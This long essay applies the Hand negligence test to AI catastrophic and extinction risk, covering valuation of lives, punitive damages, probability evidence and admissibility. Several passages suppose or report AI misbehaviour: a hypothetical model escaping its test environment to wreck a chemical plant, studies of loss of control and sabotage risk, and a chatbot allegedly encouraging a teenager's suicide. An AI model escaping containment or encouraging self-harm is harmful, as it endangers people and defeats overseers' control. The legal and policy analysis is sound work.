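A dollar figure for human extinction has no meaning as a price. In the Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026), Andrew Leigh, an Australian politician and economist, said that the value of a statistical life does not put a market price on anybody and is only a way of valuing small reductions in risk. Someone who would pay $1,000 to escape a 1 in 10,000 chance of death really does value that reduction at $1,000, even though they probably could not raise $10 million to escape certain death.

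The marginal Hand test multiplies L by a change in probability. If a precaution lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million, it lowers each living person's chance of death by the same amount. At $10 million a life, this is worth $10 to each person, or $80 billion in total. The $80 quadrillion figure, which values every living person's life at that rate, is a step in this calculation, and the calculation is sound as long as the change in risk is small. Each person's risk is the same whether or not everyone else would die too.

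Multiplying a reduction in extinction risk by $80 quadrillion exaggerates what people would give up for it when the reduction is larger than roughly one in a thousand. At $10 million a life, removing a 1 percent chance of death would be worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than the average American's share of a year's output, which Jones puts at around $85,000, and far more than most people in the world could pay.

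The figure is based on what people spend on their own safety, so it leaves out what they would pay to protect their grandchildren, or to keep everything humanity has built from ending. HSE's extra weight for accidents that kill many people at once would also raise L. There is no agreed number for either adjustment, and a court could reasonably leave both out and treat $80 quadrillion as a rough value for small changes in risk.

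### What Jones's model adds

Jones deals with larger risks by letting money become more precious as people spend more of it. In his model a person decides what share of income, *s*, to spend on reducing a single extinction risk that will arrive some years from now. At the best choice,

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V,

where δ is the risk of extinction, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, and V is the value of the person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. An American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a $10 million life is worth about 180 years of consumption. With a 1 percent risk and a deliberately low η of 0.01, the right-hand side comes to 1.8 percent. A purely selfish person would therefore give up nearly 2 percent of income every year.

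Jones's fuller calculation gives a much larger answer. He assumes a 1 percent risk over ten years, half of which spending could eliminate in principle, and that spending a full year's national output would eliminate a quarter of the total risk. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of output each year for the decade, which would reduce the risk to 0.67 percent. If a life is worth only $5 million, optimal spending falls to 8.3 percent of output. Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4 percent of output to limit deaths from Covid-19, which had a death rate of around 0.3 percent, though he doesn't claim this was the right amount.

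He then ran the model ten million times, drawing the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life from wide ranges. The best share averaged 8.1 percent but was zero in a third of the runs. It is also zero if the initial risk is 0.1 percent and everything else keeps its starting value.

In the runs where the best share to spend is zero, the catastrophe would still kill everyone, and each life is valued at $5 million or more. Spending is not worthwhile in those runs because even the first dollar reduces the expected loss by less than a dollar. Likewise, under the marginal Hand test, a plaintiff who proves that L is enormous still has to show that the untaken precaution would have reduced the risk by enough to justify its cost. Jones's percentages can't be used to prove this, since they concern what a whole country should spend and depend on risks that he assumed.

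### People who have not been born

Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. Leigh cites an estimate under which future people could outnumber everyone born so far by a billion billion to one. Whether their absence is part of the loss depends on which of two views one accepts, both of which Leigh takes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, and a person who never exists has lost nothing. On the total view, the value of an outcome is the sum of well-being across everyone who ever lives, so the loss includes all the good lives that would have followed.

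A court that adopted the total view would need a discount rate, the annual percentage by which a future loss counts for less than a present one. Suppose that eight billion people are born every 80 years forever, starting 80 years from now, and that each life is worth $10 million when the person is born.

| Discount rate | Value today of all later generations | L including people now alive |
|---|---|---|
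| 5% | about $2 quadrillion | $82 quadrillion |
| 3% | $8 quadrillion | $88 quadrillion |
| 1% | $66 quadrillion | $146 quadrillion |
| 0.1% | $960 quadrillion | $1,040 quadrillion |
| 0% | no limit | no limit |

Leigh says economists commonly discount at 3 to 5 percent. At those rates, all the people who might ever live add about a tenth or less to L. He thinks the rates make sense for money but not for lives, because a 5 percent rate implies that Christopher Columbus was worth more than all eight billion people alive today. Hand would probably have agreed, since in *Dennis* he refused to discount an evil merely for being remote in time. But with no discount, L is infinite, and the Hand test would require any precaution that lowered the risk by any amount.

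Jones avoids this problem by counting just one future generation, the same size as the present one. He values each newborn's life at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, so the total loss triples, and the best level of spending rises from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of output. On the same basis, $80 quadrillion becomes $240 quadrillion.

Courts have a practical reason to leave future generations out of the loss. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley object that the argument from future lives would require extreme sacrifices from people alive now, which democratic governments cannot demand. They maintain that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies far more spending against catastrophes. Likewise, a negligence plaintiff who counts only living people can already put the loss at $80 quadrillion, and avoids an argument about whether anyone can owe a duty to people who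 may never exist.

### Nobody sues after extinction

A court normally considers a loss twice, first to decide whether the risk of it made the defendant's conduct careless and then, if the loss has happened, to order the defendant to pay for it. No court could order payment for human extinction, because there would be no plaintiff, defendant or court left.

A damages award also wouldn't work for some disasters smaller than extinction. In the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil, a law professor at Touro University, calls any harm too large for such an award "practically non-compensable". This includes disasters that would stop the courts from functioning and those that would bankrupt the company and its insurers. He understands that liability policies now top out at around $10 billion, which would cover about a thousand deaths at $10 million a life.

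In a damages suit, therefore, a judge could consider the risk of extinction only in a case about a smaller accident. The plaintiff would argue that the developer skipped a precaution that would have prevented the accident and also made a catastrophe less likely. The judge would have to decide whether a catastrophe that didn't happen can count toward L.

Porat argues that when courts set the standard of care, they should, and mostly do, consider every foreseeable risk the conduct created. But he also thinks the law should normally make a careless defendant pay for the same risks that made the conduct careless, which he calls the alignment principle. Extinction fits this principle badly because it could affect the standard of care but never the damages.

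The law already has gaps of this kind. In most American states, damages for wrongful death include nothing for the dead person's lost enjoyment of life, although the danger of killing somebody is the strongest reason to be careful. Porat is less certain about emotional harm, for which courts rarely allow recovery. He imagines a precaution that costs 7 and would prevent an expected harm of 10, half of it emotional. A defendant who didn't take it was negligent if the full 10 counts, but not if only the recoverable 5 does. Porat says he doesn't know which figure courts would use. A defendant could cite that uncertainty against counting extinction, but the analogy isn't close, since courts restrict recovery for emotional harm partly because it is easier to fake or exaggerate than death.

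### A $50 million accident

Suppose a developer is testing a model that can operate computers by itself. The model gets out of the test environment, reaches the control system of a chemical plant and wrecks $50 million of equipment. Tighter containment would have cost $10 million. Judged before the test, it would have lowered the chance of this accident by eight percentage points, which is worth $4 million, and the chance of extinction by one in ten billion. (All these figures are invented, and nobody could prove the last one.)

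| Value of L for extinction | Extinction loss removed by containment | Total, with the $4 million | Negligent to skip a $10 million precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not counted | none | $4 million | No |
| $600 trillion | $60,000 | $4.06 million | No |
| $80 quadrillion | $8 million | $12 million | Yes |
| $240 quadrillion | $24 million | $28 million | Yes |

The owner of the plant wins only if the court counts extinction and values each life lost at close to the ordinary figure. Even then, the developer has another defense under Section 29 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, which limits liability to harms that result from "the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious". The developer could argue that the risk of extinction made its conduct negligent, but the plaintiff is suing over broken machinery.

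The Restatement illustrates the rule with a hunter who hands a loaded gun to a child. The child drops it and breaks her toe. The hunter was negligent because the child might have shot somebody, but he does not have to pay for the broken toe.

Porat disagrees with that result. In his example, a factory could install a stair railing for 80, preventing an expected loss of 30 to able-bodied workers and 60 to disabled ones. Neither risk alone would justify the railing, but together they total 90, so the employer is negligent for not installing it. Courts tend to treat the unusual risk as the only reason for finding negligence, and would probably deny compensation to an able-bodied worker who fell. Porat thinks this is a mistake, because without the ordinary risk there would have been no negligence. The third row of the table has the same structure. The risk to equipment contributes $4 million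 and the risk of extinction $8 million, so the $10 million precaution is justified only when both are counted.

In the last row, extinction alone is enough to justify the precaution. Porat would still allow recovery, since he counts even the risk to the child's toe among the risks that made the hunter negligent. Other scholars would disagree. Coleman's reply to Porat, *Mistakes, Misunderstandings, and Misalignments*, argues that tort law has its own idea of how duty and damages should fit together, and that none of Porat's examples is a problem once that idea is understood.

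The owner of the plant has a better argument, which doesn't depend on Porat being right. The gun broke the toe because it was heavy, which has nothing to do with the danger of shooting. But the model wrecked the plant by escaping its test environment, and escape is also the first step in the catastrophe that containment was meant to prevent, so the accident was a small instance of the larger danger. The developer would have a stronger defense under Section 29 if it had skipped a month of tests for whether its model could help design a pathogen, and those tests would by chance have revealed a bug that later destroyed a customer's machinery. That case would be much more like the broken toe, because the bug would be unrelated to the danger the tests were meant to detect.

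A developer that cares only about money would skip containment even if it knew a court would call the omission negligent. Containment costs $10 million. Skipping it raises the probability of the accident by eight percentage points, and the developer owes $50 million if the accident happens, so the omission adds only $4 million in expected damages. As Porat's analysis predicts, defendants take too little care when the standard of care reflects the whole risk but the damages reflect only part of it.

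### Charging for the catastrophe in advance

Because nobody could collect damages after a catastrophe that caused human extinction, Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes making developers pay for the risk of one when a smaller accident has happened and a plaintiff can sue. They would pay through punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation. The award would depend on how much uncompensable risk the developer created by deploying the system, and on how far the measures that would have prevented the smaller accident would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe.

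In the chemical plant case, skipping containment adds $8 million of expected loss from extinction, if extinction is valued at $80 quadrillion. A court could charge the developer for that loss only if the accident happened, and skipping containment raised the chance of the accident by 8 percentage points. Under a simplified version of Weil's formula, punitive damages would be $8 million divided by 8 percent, or $100 million. The developer would then owe $150 million in total if the accident happened, or $12 million on average, so paying for containment would be cheaper.

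On AXRP, Weil gave the example of a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of wiping out humanity. At $10 million a life, the expected loss is $1 billion from the first risk and $80 billion from the second. Because $80 billion is eight times the insurance limit he mentions, a single award of that size would be impossible to collect. He would spread the damages across the smaller cases of harm that such systems cause, which works only if there are enough of them.

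He acknowledges several legal obstacles. Courts now award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, but his proposal would require them for ordinary carelessness and even careful conduct. The Constitution also limits the ratio of punitive damages to compensation. The $100 million award is twice the compensation, but if containment had lowered the risk of extinction by one in a billion, the award would be $1 billion, or twenty times the compensation. There is also no precedent for basing punitive damages on a harm that never happened.

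Punitive damages calculated from the danger to eight billion people outside the case would also be hard to reconcile with *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), a Supreme Court decision that Porat discusses. Under that decision, a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harming people who are not parties to the case, although it may consider the danger to the public when deciding how reprehensible the conduct was.

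Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make these changes. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) summarizes a February 2026 talk at Harvard in which he combined punitive damages with strict liability and with compulsory insurance that would increase with a model's dangerous capabilities.

Critics also doubt that a jury could calculate the award. Experts disagree widely about the chance that AI will cause extinction, and each side would hire its own. Robin Hanson, an economist who had earlier suggested a similar scheme, wanted to limit the jury's discretion with a checklist of warning signs and a fixed formula that raised damages for each sign present. Weil considers that formula arbitrary and says that many of the signs are matters of degree. He thinks juries don't need to be accurate, because developers will still expect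 to pay roughly the right amount if juries' errors are as often too high as too low. He adds that regulators would need to know even more than juries, because they have to decide which precautions to require as well as how large the risk is.

His answer about errors fails when awards exceed what a company can pay. Suppose the right award is $80 billion, and half of juries award nothing while the other half award $160 billion. The average award is correct, but a company worth $20 billion can pay at most $20 billion, so its expected payment is only $10 billion. Compulsory insurance would help only up to the amount insurers will cover.

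The most serious objection is that the scheme needs small accidents to come first. If a model's first serious failure is the catastrophe, courts will have had no earlier case in which to award punitive damages for the risk, and a developer that expects this won't be deterred by them. Weil concedes that his proposal would work poorly if small accidents are rare. Large awards could make them even rarer, because a developer could save money by preventing them without doing much to prevent the catastrophe. Weil therefore wants the award to depend heavily on whether preventing the small accident would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe. A jury would then have to estimate that reduction as well as the risk itself.

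## Whether the probability can be estimated for a frontier model

In the marginal Hand test, P is the amount by which the untaken precaution would have reduced the chance that this release leads to catastrophe. Public debate about AI mostly concerns a much larger number, the chance that AI as a whole leads to catastrophe.

### One release and all of AI

Suppose that developers make a thousand releases, each with an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of causing human extinction. The chance that at least one of them does so is

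1 − (1 − 0.00001)<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 0.00995,

or about 1 percent. Suppose also that another month of testing would remove a tenth of the risk from any one release. With extinction valued at $80 quadrillion, these invented figures give three very different expected losses.

| What the probability describes | Probability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| All thousand releases together | about 1 in 100 | $800 trillion |
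| One release | 1 in 100,000 | $800 billion |
| The part of one release's risk that a month of testing removes | 1 in 1,000,000 | $80 billion |

A court deciding whether one developer should have tested for another month needs the figure in the last row. A plaintiff who used the first row instead would overstate the value of that testing by a factor of ten thousand.

Dividing the total risk by the number of releases doesn't give the risk from each one, because a few of the most capable models may account for most of the total. The risk that a release adds also depends on what people can already get elsewhere, since withholding a model does little good if a rival's model offers a criminal the same help. Even a perfect estimate of the risk from one release wouldn't show how much of it the precaution would have removed.

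Some published figures compare the risk with and without a precaution, but the precautions are far larger than any one company could take. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying international limits on AI, uses a scenario in which development at full speed has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The chance falls to about 40 percent if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. The paper takes both numbers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents them as inputs to a scenario rather than estimates.

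### Surveys and forecasts

A plaintiff could most easily find evidence about the total risk from AI. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. On one question, the researchers gave a median chance of 5 percent that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean was about 14 percent because some researchers gave very high figures.

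Forecasters disagree at least as much. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses predictions from superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts, and from experts on particular dangers. The superforecasters put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1 percent (range 0.55 to 1.23 percent), and the experts put it at 6 percent (range 3.41 to 10 percent). Both figures cover extinction from any cause, so AI accounts for only part of each.

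Language models agree with one another about existential risk from AI more than people do. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports an average answer of 10.2 percent and a median of 10 percent. The spread was narrower among models released since March 2026, and 88 percent of answers named loss of control over AI as the main cause. But developers train these models on much of the same text, so similar answers from two hundred models are far weaker evidence than similar answers from two hundred independent witnesses. The answer also rose with the price of the model, from 7 percent for a typical model at the lowest price to 13.2 percent at the highest, and a court has no clear reason to prefer either figure.

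Surveys of researchers, like executives' own warnings, would give a plaintiff evidence that the danger isn't far-fetched in Lord Reid's sense. But a researcher who answers "5 percent" has not considered the defendant's model or how another month of testing would have changed it.

### What developers measure and publish

The developer knows far more about its own model than any survey respondent does, and it may have published a report on the model's risks. These reports tend to describe catastrophic risk in words rather than numbers. In a 2025 pilot report on sabotage, for example, Anthropic judged the risk from its model Claude Opus 4 to be very low but not completely negligible.

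A court can't calculate an expected loss from the word "low", which one reader might take to mean 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in 10 million. For a loss of $80 quadrillion, the expected loss is $80 trillion at the first probability and $8 billion at the second. A plaintiff's lawyer could ask the people who wrote the report, under oath, what range they had in mind. If they answered that they had never discussed one, that would be useful evidence about how carefully they had decided.

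Scientists sometimes avoid numbers deliberately. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) describes a talk at CERN on the safety of the Large Hadron Collider. A listener said that the speaker, the physicist John Ellis, had "very wisely" not used the word "probability", and Ellis agreed. The listener's reason was that critics could multiply any probability, however small, by the destruction of the Earth. The safety claims also grew more confident as they passed from one group to the next. The main technical paper found no risk "of any significance whatsoever", CERN's safety group wrote that there was no conceivable danger, and a policy committee called the group's report proof. An AI developer has the same reason to avoid numbers, and its summary of a technical report could likewise be more confident than the report itself.

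Developers typically test whether a model has a dangerous ability, such as writing working attack code, and add safeguards if it passes a set threshold. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that this procedure never measures risk itself. It therefore can't show whether the safeguards are enough or how much they reduce the risk, and the Hand test requires knowing that reduction.

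Uplift trials come closer to estimating the probability, because they compare what people can do with and without a model. In an exercise by the research organization RAND, published in 2024, teams played terrorists planning a biological attack, and using a language model made little difference to their plans. The exercise tested models that developers have long since replaced, and it assessed only written plans. It doesn't show how many real terrorists would attempt an attack or how many people they would kill.

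Other researchers test how a model behaves when it works by itself. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) combines several test results into a score for how close a model is to conditions in which people could lose control of it. The researchers then ran models through long simulated tasks and found a correlation of 0.57 between the score and the failures. GPT-5.2 had relatively few failures, while Gemini 3 Pro, with similar abilities, was more prone to them. A court could use such a score to compare two models, or one model before and after a safeguard is added. But half the score doesn't mean half the probability of a catastrophe, and the simulations contain no catastrophes to check the score against.

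The developer holds most of this evidence. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that companies reveal too little about their testing and safety practices for outsiders to verify the companies' claims or establish liability after an accident. A plaintiff can demand the test results only once a lawsuit reaches the pre-trial exchange of documents, which is too late to help them decide whether to sue.

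### A risk model for ransomware

Engineers estimate the chance of rare accidents at nuclear plants by breaking each accident into steps. A fault tree works backwards from the accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it, while an event tree works forwards from a first failure and gives each branch a probability. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, finds that scenarios for AI catastrophes have become more sophisticated, but that few methods exist for estimating their probabilities.

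Murray and colleagues, several of whom work at the research organization SaferAI, have gone further than most. They built nine models of how AI could increase losses from cyberattacks. In the one that human experts worked on, criminals of middling skill break into a small company through software exposed to the internet, copy its files, encrypt them and demand a ransom. The model calculates

expected annual loss = criminal groups × attempts per group × chance of success × damage per success.

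An attack has several steps, such as getting in, running the malicious program and spreading through the network. The attackers have to succeed at every step, so their overall chance of success is the chance of the first step multiplied by the chance of each later step, given success so far. Modest changes at several steps can therefore produce a proportionally larger change in the overall chance.

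| Input | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 12 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 10% | 15% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $220,000 |
| Expected annual loss | $20 million | about $47.5 million |

The loss more than doubles even though no input rises by more than half. Errors also multiply, so if each of the four inputs could be wrong by a factor of two, the result could be wrong by a factor of sixteen in either direction.

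For the column without AI, Murray and colleagues used crime statistics, case studies and reports from before criminals used AI much, and had a specialist check the values. For the column with AI, they invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts estimated each input assuming an AI that could complete a particular hacking task but nothing harder. The tasks came from two public tests, Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software vulnerabilities). With ten inputs and five tasks from each test, the full exercise called for 50 estimates from each expert. Each estimate included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay in that range. The experts then discussed their disagreements in a session run by superforecasters and estimated everything again.

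A computer combined the answers by picking one expert at random, drawing a value for every input from that expert's ranges and multiplying the values. It repeated this many times to produce a spread of possible annual losses, which Murray and colleagues express as multiples of the loss without AI. They ran the calculation for the best AI available in October 2025 and for a future AI that could complete every task in both tests.

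The spread was wide and lopsided. For the human experts, a few very high estimates pulled the mean above the range that held the middle half of the results, so at least three-quarters of the results were below the mean. This matters in court because the Hand test uses the expected loss, which is a mean. The experts were even less certain about the future AI.

Murray and colleagues then gave the same questions to the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, instructing it to answer as five imaginary specialists. Its probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of criminal groups, were as much as 70 percent lower. After the computer multiplied the estimates together, the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large with the human experts' estimates as with the language model's. One human expert gave an estimate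 that was a third of the figure without AI, apparently having overlooked that figure.

The language model supplied the estimates for the other eight attacks. In seven of the nine risk models, AI as of October 2025 increased losses. Losses decreased in the models for government espionage and for ransomware at large companies, partly because the language model gave narrower ranges than the figures it started from. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage, and opposing counsel would cite that advice to the jury.

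Their models also compare a world in which criminals have full use of an AI's dangerous abilities with one in which AI gives them no help, but a court would need to compare one developer's release with and without one safeguard. The method could be adapted by asking experts to estimate each input twice, once for each case. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes how to turn the inputs into the yearly probability of at least one successful incident and its expected impact, which is close to the form needed for the Hand test. But ransomware is about the easiest AI risk to estimate this way, since criminals attack companies all the time and somebody has counted at least some of the losses. There would be almost no such data for an engineered pandemic or an AI that escapes human control.

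### Asking underwriters to price a story

Insurers sometimes have to price disasters that have never happened. Under the federal terrorism insurance program, the Treasury asked them to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on September 19, 2023. The bomb contains 100 pounds of TNT and spreads radioactive cesium, which the wind carries about ten kilometers northeast. The estimates had to cover damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

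Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose doing this routinely for AI. They think a more basic problem than the missing probabilities is that nobody can list all the events that need one. Under their proposal, one team would write detailed stories of AI catastrophes. A separate group of underwriters would estimate how likely each story was over a given period and how much it would cost, and would revise its figures as real events occurred. The agency running the process would combine the estimates, publish them with the story and commission the next one. Over time, the stories would cover more of the possible disasters.

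In one scenario, a terrorist asks an AI for poisons he can make cheaply from easily bought materials. He gets into a laboratory, makes five vials of nerve agent and leaves traces in twenty New York subway cars during the morning rush, exposing 5,000 passengers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that underwriters put the chance of this attack at 1 in 10,000 a year and the loss at $20 billion. The expected loss is then $2 million a year. If a filter on chemistry questions would lower the chance to 1 in 12,500, the expected loss would fall to $1.6 million, so the filter would be worth $400,000 a year for this scenario alone.

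The proposal suits the marginal Hand test better than most of the evidence does. Carpenter and colleagues want stories to include a point where a different action by a person or machine would have prevented the disaster. That action can be the untaken precaution, and underwriters can price the story with and without it.

The probability is the weak point. In the Atlanta exercise, the Treasury asked only how large the losses would be, which insurers can work out from what they know about buildings and medical bills. They have no comparable knowledge of how often terrorists will ask an AI for nerve agents. Scenarios can also mislead, because each added detail makes a scenario less likely to happen exactly as written but often makes it sound more convincing. Underwriters who price twenty versions of the same attack and add up the results will count it many times over, and their total will still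 leave out anything nobody has imagined.

Carpenter and colleagues reply that their process would still do better than relying only on past events, and that carefully pricing an implausible scenario could calm exaggerated fears as well as correct complacency. The first point is convincing for disasters with a clear mechanism. The prices would be informed guesses, but people with no stake in the release would make them before anyone knew how it turned out.

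### When the argument for safety may be wrong

A developer might go further than "low" and offer an expert who calculates that the chance of catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why such a number deserves little trust even if the expert is honest and competent. The calculation gives the chance of catastrophe if the argument behind it is sound. The chance that a court wants also has to cover the possibility that the argument is wrong:

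P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

where X is the catastrophe, A means that the argument is sound, and the upright line means "given".

In their example, the argument looks very solid and has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. They suppose that even if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is only 1 in 1,000. The first product is about one in a billion. The second is 1 in 1,000 times 1 in 1,000, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the expert's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

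The expected loss depends heavily on the third input, the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. A model can be safe even if the argument for its safety is flawed. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 1,000 and extinction is valued at $80 quadrillion, each percentage point added to the third input raises the expected loss by $800 billion.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Total chance of catastrophe | Expected loss |
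|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 | $8 trillion |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million | $80 billion |
| 1 in a million | about 2 in a billion | $160 million |

Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what this input should be. They have better evidence about the chance of a flaw. One analysis of biomedical journals estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers never need retracting. Roughly 11 percent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. Hospital staff get about 1 or 2 percent of drug doses wrong, even though the arithmetic is simple and lives depend on it.

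One safety argument in the collider debates was flawed. A safety report for an earlier American collider had relied on the fact that natural collisions in space had not destroyed the Earth or the Moon. But nobody could have observed the opposite, since observers exist only on planets that have survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed the flaw in 2005, after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected calculation still put the risk below one in a trillion a year, so the report's conclusion was right even though its argument was not sound.

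Ord and colleagues argue that when an estimate is already close to zero, an unreliable argument is more likely to understate the danger than overstate it, because almost any other value is higher. They also apply this reasoning to their own paper. If there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and the expert's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the combined estimate is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the expert's figure.

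For the marginal Hand test, the chance of a flaw matters only if a precaution would reduce it. Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations, finding independent arguments for the same conclusion, and having one team attack the safety case while another defends it. Suppose that an outside review would halve the chance of an undetected flaw, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, and that the developer would hold the model back if the review found one. The review would then reduce the expected loss by $40 billion with the middle row's figures and by $40 million with the bottom row's. A review costing $5 million would pass in either case, so here the Hand test gives the same answer across most of the disputed range, which is rare. A delay costing $1 billion would pass with the middle row's figures but fail with the bottom row's.

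### Whether a judge would admit the evidence

Federal courts and most state courts test expert evidence under the Supreme Court's decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Before a jury hears an expert, the judge considers whether the expert's method can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, what its error rate is, and whether the field accepts it. Since 2023, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence has expressly required the side offering the expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's requirements, including sufficient facts and reliable methods.

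Courts should readily admit capability tests, since another laboratory can repeat them. An expert who uses a risk model for ransomware has a reasonable chance of being allowed to testify, especially if the testimony gives a range. An expert who testifies that a safeguard would have lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a million would have much more trouble, because nobody can check the prediction or say how often such predictions are wrong. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of experts who relied in part on studies of infant mice injected with massive doses of industrial chemicals to blame those chemicals for a worker's lung cancer. The Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion when the gap between the data and the conclusion is too great, and an estimate of extinction risk based on benchmark scores surely leaves a greater gap than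 the one in *Joiner*.

Courts, however, often decide hard scientific disputes about drugs and toxic chemicals. *Daubert* itself was about whether Bendectin, a pill for morning sickness, caused birth defects. Judges in such cases hear toxicologists and epidemiologists disagree about animal studies and small increases in risk, and they rule without waiting for certainty. On this view, courts need no new approach for AI. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a similar argument from the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. The engineers who warned against the launch had no large statistical trials either. Probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and contested, and people have to derive them from experts' qualitative judgments because they cannot avoid making a choice.

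The opposing view is that courts can handle drug cases because researchers have counted the injuries. The manufacturer's expert in *Daubert* could cite more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients. Carpenter and colleagues note that when a new drug might damage the liver, doctors already know what liver damage looks like and what it costs, so the open question is how often the drug causes it. Medicine took more than a century to develop the vocabulary, tests and reporting systems that make such counting possible. Nobody has a record of how often frontier models cause catastrophes, except that none has yet caused human extinction. That evidence has the same defect as the Earth's survival in the collider report.

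The second view is right about extinction, and the first is right about most of the smaller harms a frontier model might do. Drug cases are also usually about whether a product caused an injury that has already happened, which is easier to determine than how likely a future injury was. The dispute over the Cassini space probe is a closer match. In 1997 opponents asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop its launch because it carried 32.8 kilograms of plutonium. According to Johnson, the judge used quantified costs and probabilities in refusing. Rockets have launched and failed often enough for engineers to estimate the chance of an accident. A judge with no such record would have to examine how the developer reached its conclusion, as Johnson recommends, or exclude the number and leave the plaintiff to argue about P qualitatively.

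### Foreseeability and hindsight

A plaintiff must also show that the harm was foreseeable, which is easier for a broad kind of harm than for a particular chain of events. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, imagines a hospital whose AI agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list for surgery, and the patient dies. The developer says nobody could have predicted this particular error, and the patient's family replies that anybody could have predicted that an agent scheduling surgery might hurt someone. Weil and the legal scholar Maarten Herbosch would accept the broader description, while van der Merwe and colleagues think it is unclear how courts will decide.

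Abungu argues that courts should treat it as foreseeable that autonomous agents can injure people through malfunction, misuse or misalignment (pursuing goals their developers did not intend). Developers chose to build systems they can't fully explain, usually for better performance, so in his view they should not escape liability by pointing to the resulting unpredictability. His proposal mainly concerns whether the developer owed a duty. Courts would still examine the facts closely to decide whether the developer breached it.

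Foreseeability in this sense doesn't provide a value for P, and the broad description can distort the calculation. The event in "an agent might injure someone" is quite likely but usually causes modest harm, while the event in "an agent might escape control and kill everyone" is far less likely and vastly worse. A court that took P from the first description and L from the second would find almost any developer negligent.

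In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) suggest that courts examine how an AI system operates, including its safety architecture, as evidence of how much care the people behind it took. This evidence depends less on prediction, since a missing safeguard is easier to prove than a probability. It shows which precaution was not taken, but not whether that precaution was worth its cost.

A jury considers the probability of an accident after it has happened, and people who know that something happened tend to think it was more likely than it seemed beforehand. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested this in 1995 by asking people to judge a city's decision about whether to pay for a precaution against flooding. Three-quarters of those who judged the decision in advance thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the expense. Most of those who were told that a flood had followed thought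 the city had been negligent not to pay.

Some of this reaction is reasonable. If an expert put the chance of an accident at one in a billion and the accident then happened, the expert's argument was almost certainly flawed. The odds of a flaw are about a thousand to one on the numbers in Ord and colleagues' example. But the jury has to decide whether a reasonable developer would have found the flaw before the release, and the accident is much weaker evidence of that. In a case about a smaller accident, jurors are therefore likely to overestimate the chance of that accident. It is less clear whether they would also overestimate the chance of an extinction that didn't happen, since they might equally take the limited damage as proof that the safeguards had worked.

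## What counts as the burden when the precaution is delay or not releasing

Keeping a bargee aboard the *Anna C* would have meant paying his wages and limiting his freedom. Possible precautions for a frontier model range from another week of tests to never releasing it, so the burden (B) can range from a few engineers' time to all the good the model would have done.

### From more testing to no release

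Testing is usually the cheapest precaution. It requires staff and computing power but little else, unless it delays the launch. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, discusses a suit over the death of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after a chatbot allegedly encouraged him. Raine's estate accuses OpenAI of compressing months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch the model, GPT-4o, a day before Google's Gemini. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly.

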